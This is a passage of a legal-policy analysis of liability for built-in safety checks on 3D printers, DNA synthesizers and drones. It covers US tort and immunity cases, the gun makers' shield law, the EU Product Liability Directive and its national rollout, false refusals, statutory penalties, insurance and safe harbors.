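A private hazard list might also raise the question of whether information is a product. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), a federal appeals court rejected a product liability claim by two people who became seriously ill after relying on a mushroom encyclopedia. The court distinguished the ideas in a book from aeronautical charts, which it described as technical tools. A hazard list that only software reads looks more like a chart than a book of ideas.

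Standards bodies such as ASTM also face some risk of liability. In 1996 New Jersey's highest court upheld a negligence verdict against a blood-bank association after a patient caught HIV from a transfusion. The association set the standards that blood banks followed and had not recommended a screening test. Courts in other states might not extend liability that far.

### The state that approved the standard

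Governments can be sued only to the extent that they allow it. The federal government allows many negligence suits but keeps its immunity for policy judgments. In *Berkovitz v. United States* (1988), a case about a child who caught polio from a vaccine, the Supreme Court held that this immunity does not cover an official who ignores a specific mandatory rule.

If NIST decided to accept a 3% miss rate in the DNA screeners it verifies, that decision would probably be protected as policy. But if NIST approved a screener without running a test that its own rules required, victims would have a much better claim. After a gunman killed nine people at a Charleston church in 2015, an appeals court allowed claims that an FBI examiner had not followed mandatory procedures when checking his purchase of the gun. The government settled for $88 million.

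New York's immunity rules also protect the state. The printer law permits but does not require the state to keep its library of gun files, as Public.Law's *N.Y. Executive Law Section 837-AA* shows, so the clerk would find it hard to argue that the state had a duty to add this file.

State approval would not automatically protect the printer's maker either. American courts generally treat compliance with a safety standard as evidence of a good design, but not conclusive proof. The maker could still lose a lawsuit if it knew its check missed a popular gun file and waited months to fix the check.

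### Does adding or removing a check change the risk?

Adding a voluntary check might create a duty the maker did not have before, especially if the maker advertises that the machine "cannot" make guns and a school relies on the claim. Leaving the check out is also risky, because a claimant can point to competitors' checks as a reasonable alternative design. Federal evidence rules at least prevent claimants from using a later improvement to prove that the earlier design was defective.

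If the owner removes the check, older cases about interlocks help the manufacturer. In *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice* (1980), a plastic-molding machine had a safety gate, and the employer cut a hole in it to suit its production. A worker reached through the hole and the machine crushed his hand. New York's highest court held that the manufacturer was not liable because the employer had substantially altered a safe design.

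Later New York cases limited this defense. *Lopez v. Precision Papers* (1986) let a claim proceed where the maker had deliberately made a forklift's guard removable. *Liriano v. Hobart* (1998), about a meat grinder with its guard removed, held that a maker may still have to warn users about the danger of altering a product. A printer maker that offers a menu option to disable the check would therefore be in a weaker position than one whose customer replaced the firmware.

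Someone who volunteers for a safety task can usually stop, provided that stopping does not leave people worse off than if the task had never begun. When DJI withdrew its blocks, it announced the change and kept its warnings, which should defeat most claims from people who say they relied on the blocks. An airport would have to show that it had relied on them, for example by deciding not to buy its own drone detectors.

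A defective-design claim looks more dangerous for DJI. The company ran its no-fly zones for about a decade, so it could not easily argue that blocking flights was impractical. But it could argue that the blocks delayed rescuers, that regulators had chosen warnings rather than blocks, and that the pilot was responsible. No court appears to have ruled on this.

### The gun makers' shield

The Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act (2005) bars most lawsuits against gun manufacturers and dealers over crimes that other people commit with their products. Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Smith & Wesson Brands, Inc. v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* (2025) explains that the act makes an exception for companies that "knowingly violated a State or Federal statute applicable to the sale or marketing" of guns, if the violation was a proximate cause of the harm.

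In that case Mexico sued seven manufacturers and a distributor over guns that traffickers took across the border. The Supreme Court unanimously held that the act barred the suit but did not give the industry blanket immunity, according to Just Security's *SCOTUS Rules for Gun Manufacturers in Mexico Suit But Denies Blanket Immunity*. The court found Mexico's allegations that the companies aided and abetted illegal sales too weak. Federalist Society's *Smith & Wesson v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* likewise describes the ruling as leaving many questions open. One, raised in the separate opinions, is whether a court must find a company guilty of a violation before victims can use the exception (Federalist Society).

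The decision is a limited guide for printers because the act protects sellers of guns, ammunition and their parts, and neither a general-purpose printer nor detection software is any of these. Oddly, the licensed maker of a factory pistol would probably have a federal defense against the clerk's lawsuit, but the maker of a printer that failed to block a homemade pistol would not.

The court's reasoning could still make it hard to portray a printer maker as a gunman's accomplice, because it treated failing to stop other people's crimes as different from helping to commit them. But claims of negligence and defective design do not require the maker to have helped a criminal on purpose, and the court did not decide how those claims would work for other dual-use products.

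### The same case in Europe

The clerk would have an easier claim in much of Europe. The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), makes manufacturers pay for injuries from defective products even if they were not careless. It covers products that go on the market from December 9, 2026. Software counts as a product, whether it runs on the printer or a remote server. A digital service that a machine needs for one of its functions counts as a component if the machine's maker supplies or authorizes it. The clerk could therefore sue both the printer's maker and the screening company over the screening company's mistake.

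The hazard list is less clearly a product. The directive's introductory notes exclude information from the definition of a product, so a published list of gun designs would probably not count as one. The same list inside a paid screening service would be part of the service.

Under European Union law, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. For a product "whose very purpose is to prevent damage", such as a smoke alarm, courts must consider whether it failed in that purpose. Detection software fits that description well, but a printer with a built-in check fits it less well because its main purpose is printing. Even for the software, a court would weigh a missed detection against all the other circumstances, and people are not entitled to expect a check that never misses.

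The robber's crime is also less of an obstacle to the clerk's claim, because a third party's act does not reduce the manufacturer's liability when a defect also caused the damage. The clerk would still have to prove that the defect was one of the causes, and national courts might disagree about how to treat a deliberate crime.

Normally the clerk must prove the defect too, which is hard if the check is a trained classifier that few people understand. The directive helps in several ways:

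- A court can order the maker to disclose relevant evidence, and will presume a defect if it refuses.
- A court will also presume a defect if the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage, including a rule that the machine must keep logs.
- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the clerk need only show that a defect is likely.

The maker can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

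Manufacturers can remain responsible for as long as they control the software. Even if the check worked on the day of sale, a maker can be liable for a defect caused by a later update, or by the lack of one needed to keep the product safe. It is generally not liable for the lack of a security update that the owner refused to install. The right to compensation normally expires after ten years, so a maker's liability for a synthesizer might end while a laboratory is still using it.

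Manufacturers have a defense if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. The maker of a DNA screener that missed an AI-redesigned toxin could plausibly have argued this before October 2025, when Wittmann and colleagues published their results in *Science*. The argument would be much weaker now, because the defense depends on the most advanced accessible knowledge, not on what the company knew. Some countries can exclude this defense, and Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports that Finland will continue to do so.

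The directive does not apply to free, open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. If a synthesizer maker built IBBIS's free screening tool into its machine, the maker would be liable for the tool's defects, but IBBIS probably would not. A larger manufacturer can agree not to recover its losses from a small company that sells it software, but no contract can limit what either company owes the injured person.

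Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) warns that a substantial modification or update after the directive's start date may also bring older machines under the new rules. Under the directive's default definition, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the maker had not foreseen in its risk assessment, and creates or increases a hazard. An update that adds a gun check should not qualify, because it reduces the danger, but one that removes a drone's no-fly zones might. DJI removed its zones in Europe before the directive applied, but another manufacturer doing so in 2027 would need to consider the directive.

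### Which countries are ready

Member states have to write the directive into national law by December 9, 2026, and many will be late. In late summer Reed Smith counted three that had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania). Another 12 had drafts, seven had taken first steps, and five (Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain) had made no known progress.

Germany's parliament passed its new product liability law in early October (*Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*, press release, 2026). Sweden's proposed law would take effect on January 1, 2027, over three weeks late (Sveriges riksdag, *Civilutskottet säger ja till en ny produktansvarslag*, 2026). Austria's government had still not put a bill before parliament on December 4 (Januschewsky, *Neue Produkthaftung*, 2026).

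The delay matters because an injured person generally cannot enforce the directive itself against a private company. Courts in countries that are late in implementing it should interpret existing law to fit the directive as far as they can, but they can't rewrite that law. A clerk shot in Vienna might therefore have a weaker claim than one shot in Budapest until Austria implements the directive.

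### When the check refuses a harmless job

If the check wrongly blocks a tube that a small company sells, and the company loses its main product, the law treats the error very differently because the loss is purely financial.

American courts generally do not allow tort claims for purely financial losses from a defective product, so a company with such losses would have to rely on its contract with the seller. Sales law implies a promise that goods are fit for their ordinary purpose, but sellers can often disclaim it or limit the remedy to a repair or refund, and a refund on a $250 printer would not cover the loss of a product line.

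The European directive would not help either. It compensates people rather than companies, does not cover purely financial loss, and defines a defect as a lack of safety, not a lack of usefulness.

Liability is different when a refusal leads to physical injury. If a check keeps a search team's drone from taking off and a missing child dies, the family could argue that the maker carelessly prevented a rescue. They would have to show that the drone would have found the child in time, and that the maker had reason to know its check could block rescuers. DJI's accounts of delayed emergency flights would have helped to show the second point.

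A law that requires machines to fail closed complicates such claims. Under the EU's product liability directive, a manufacturer can escape liability by proving that complying with the law caused the defect. The maker of a synthesizer that refused every job during an outage could use that defense if the law required the refusal. Machines that fail open carry a different risk, because the directive's notes suggest that a connected product may be defective if it becomes unsafe when it loses its connection.

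Under these rules, manufacturers may have to pay for injuries when a check misses a harmful use, but seldom for the financial loss when it wrongly refuses a job. A company applying the earlier formula for when to refuse will therefore count the harm but leave out much of the cost of false refusals. It will tend to refuse too many jobs if liability for misses is a serious threat, but if that threat is remote, customer complaints will push it toward refusing too few.

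### Penalties in the special laws

Laws written for these machines mostly punish selling one without a check or failing to screen. They barely address a compliant check that misses a harmful use.

| Law or proposal | Who can sue | Main penalty | Defense or protection |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New York's printer law | Attorney general, or anyone the violation harms | $5,000 per "qualified product", for gun industry members only | Sales to approved gunsmiths |
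| California's June draft | State and local government lawyers, or anyone harmed | Up to $25,000 per violation | Sellers who had checked the state's list |
| California's printer law as enacted | Not specified | None specified | Sharing gun files to develop blocking technology |
| California's existing gun-industry law | State and local government lawyers, or anyone harmed | Compensation and court orders | Depends on meeting the industry standard of conduct |
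| S. 3741 | US attorney general | Up to $500,000 for individuals and $750,000 for others | Grace period after a failed audit or test |

New York's $5,000 fine may apply to almost nobody. The New York State Senate's *Section 396-EEEE Three-dimensional printers* (2026) limits it to gun industry members and sets it per "qualified product". The New York State Senate's *Section 898-A Definitions* (2026) defines both terms to cover guns, ammunition, their parts and the code for making them, but not printers. The legislature seems to have borrowed the fine from the state's gun-industry law, which sets the same amount, according to Giffords' *Gun Industry Immunity in New York*.

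New York's other enforcement provisions are stronger. The attorney general can ask a court to stop illegal sales and recover the money a company made from them. The clerk could also sue if the printer had no blocking technology. It is less clear whether one missed file would be a violation, since the definition requires technology "capable of ensuring" that the printer runs only jobs found to be harmless. A company whose printer met the state's performance standard would have a strong defense.

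California removed most of the enforcement provisions from its printer bill in August, including the right to sue and, as Fabbaloo noted, the $25,000 penalty. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, the June draft had also protected retailers, distributors and importers that confirmed a printer was on the state's approved list before selling it. That protection was sensible because a shop can't test a detection algorithm. The final act, as posted on CalMatters, includes neither the penalty nor the protection.

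The act sets no penalty for selling a printer without a check, but it makes the sale unlawful, so a seller could still face a large claim under other California laws. The state's unfair competition law lets prosecutors seek up to $2,500 for each violation of another law. California also presumes negligence when someone breaks a safety law and causes the kind of injury that law was meant to prevent.

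California's Firearm Industry Responsibility Act covers some 3D printers and milling machines, but only those marketed, sold, designed or intended for making guns. Their sellers must have reasonable controls, and people harmed by a violation can sue.

The U.S. Senate bill on DNA screening creates no new right for victims to sue and does not give companies immunity, so victims could probably still bring injury claims under state law. The bill does not specify whether its maximum penalty applies to each order or each lawsuit. It also cites a nonexistent paragraph for a grace period, presumably meaning the preceding paragraph.

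The European Commission's Biotech Act proposal, whose final text may change, could indirectly affect compensation. If its screening requirements become law and count as product safety rules, courts could presume under the Product Liability Directive that a synthesizer is defective when its maker has broken them. That would be much more serious for a small manufacturer than an occasional fine.

### Strict liability, insurance and safe harbors

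Under strict liability, a company pays for harm even if it took reasonable care. Supporters argue that manufacturers know their checks' error rates, can improve them and can spread the cost over every machine they sell, while an injured person can do none of these things. Strict liability also gives a company a reason to do better than the official minimum.

The main argument against strict liability is that a criminal's choice is largely outside the company's control. A printer maker that had to pay for every shooting with a printed gun might make its printers refuse all tubular parts, or leave the market. DNA suppliers could similarly refuse to make viral sequences that vaccine researchers need. Strict liability would work better if companies also had to compensate customers for false refusals, but neither American nor European product law generally requires that.

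European politicians are debating AI liability more broadly. The Commission proposed a separate directive on it in 2022 and withdrew the proposal in 2025. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new AI liability rules, while the center-right said the EU already had enough regulation. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, compared AI to an exploding phone charger. Her comparison is a better fit for a check that malfunctions than for one that a criminal exploits.

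Compulsory insurance would help cover damages that many defendants can't pay. Germany already requires it for drones. Insurers could also charge less for machines with better checks, which would reward good design without a regulator having to specify it. In 2017, Farquhar, Cotton-Barratt and Snyder-Beattie proposed liability insurance as one way to put a price on the danger of risky pathogen research.

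Insurance is plausible for drone collisions, which are fairly common and limited in size. Insurers would have more trouble with printed guns, because policies usually exclude the user's deliberate crimes and there is little data on how often checks fail. For a pandemic, insurance could cover only a tiny part of the loss. RAND Europe's estimate of that loss starts at €12 trillion, whereas the American insurance system for nuclear accidents, one of the largest of its kind, provides roughly $16 billion. No DNA company could pay for a pandemic, so the threat of liability can't give companies a full incentive to prevent one. This is a strong reason to rely on mandatory screening and testing rather than lawsuits.

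A safe harbor protects a company from liability if it meets stated conditions. It can encourage companies to adopt an imperfect check, since they know in advance what they must do. But companies may then do only the minimum, leaving victims to bear the losses when the standard is wrong. That would be especially bad for gun files and redesigned toxins, because a standard can become outdated within months.

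The SAFETY Act, which Congress passed in 2002 to encourage anti-terrorism technology, combines a safe harbor with insurance. The Department of Homeland Security reviews a product, and the seller must carry a set amount of insurance. In return, the law caps the seller's liability arising from an act of terrorism at that amount. DNA screening software might qualify, since the law covers services and software for detecting or preventing terrorism. A check built into a gun would fit less well because most shootings are not terrorism.

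For printers and synthesizers, a conditional safe harbor looks better than full immunity. A maker would keep its protection only if it updated the hazard list on time, passed independent tests for both kinds of error, and fixed known misses quickly. In the New York case, the clerk's claim would depend on why a design that had been online for six months was still missing from the list, and on whether the maker knew.
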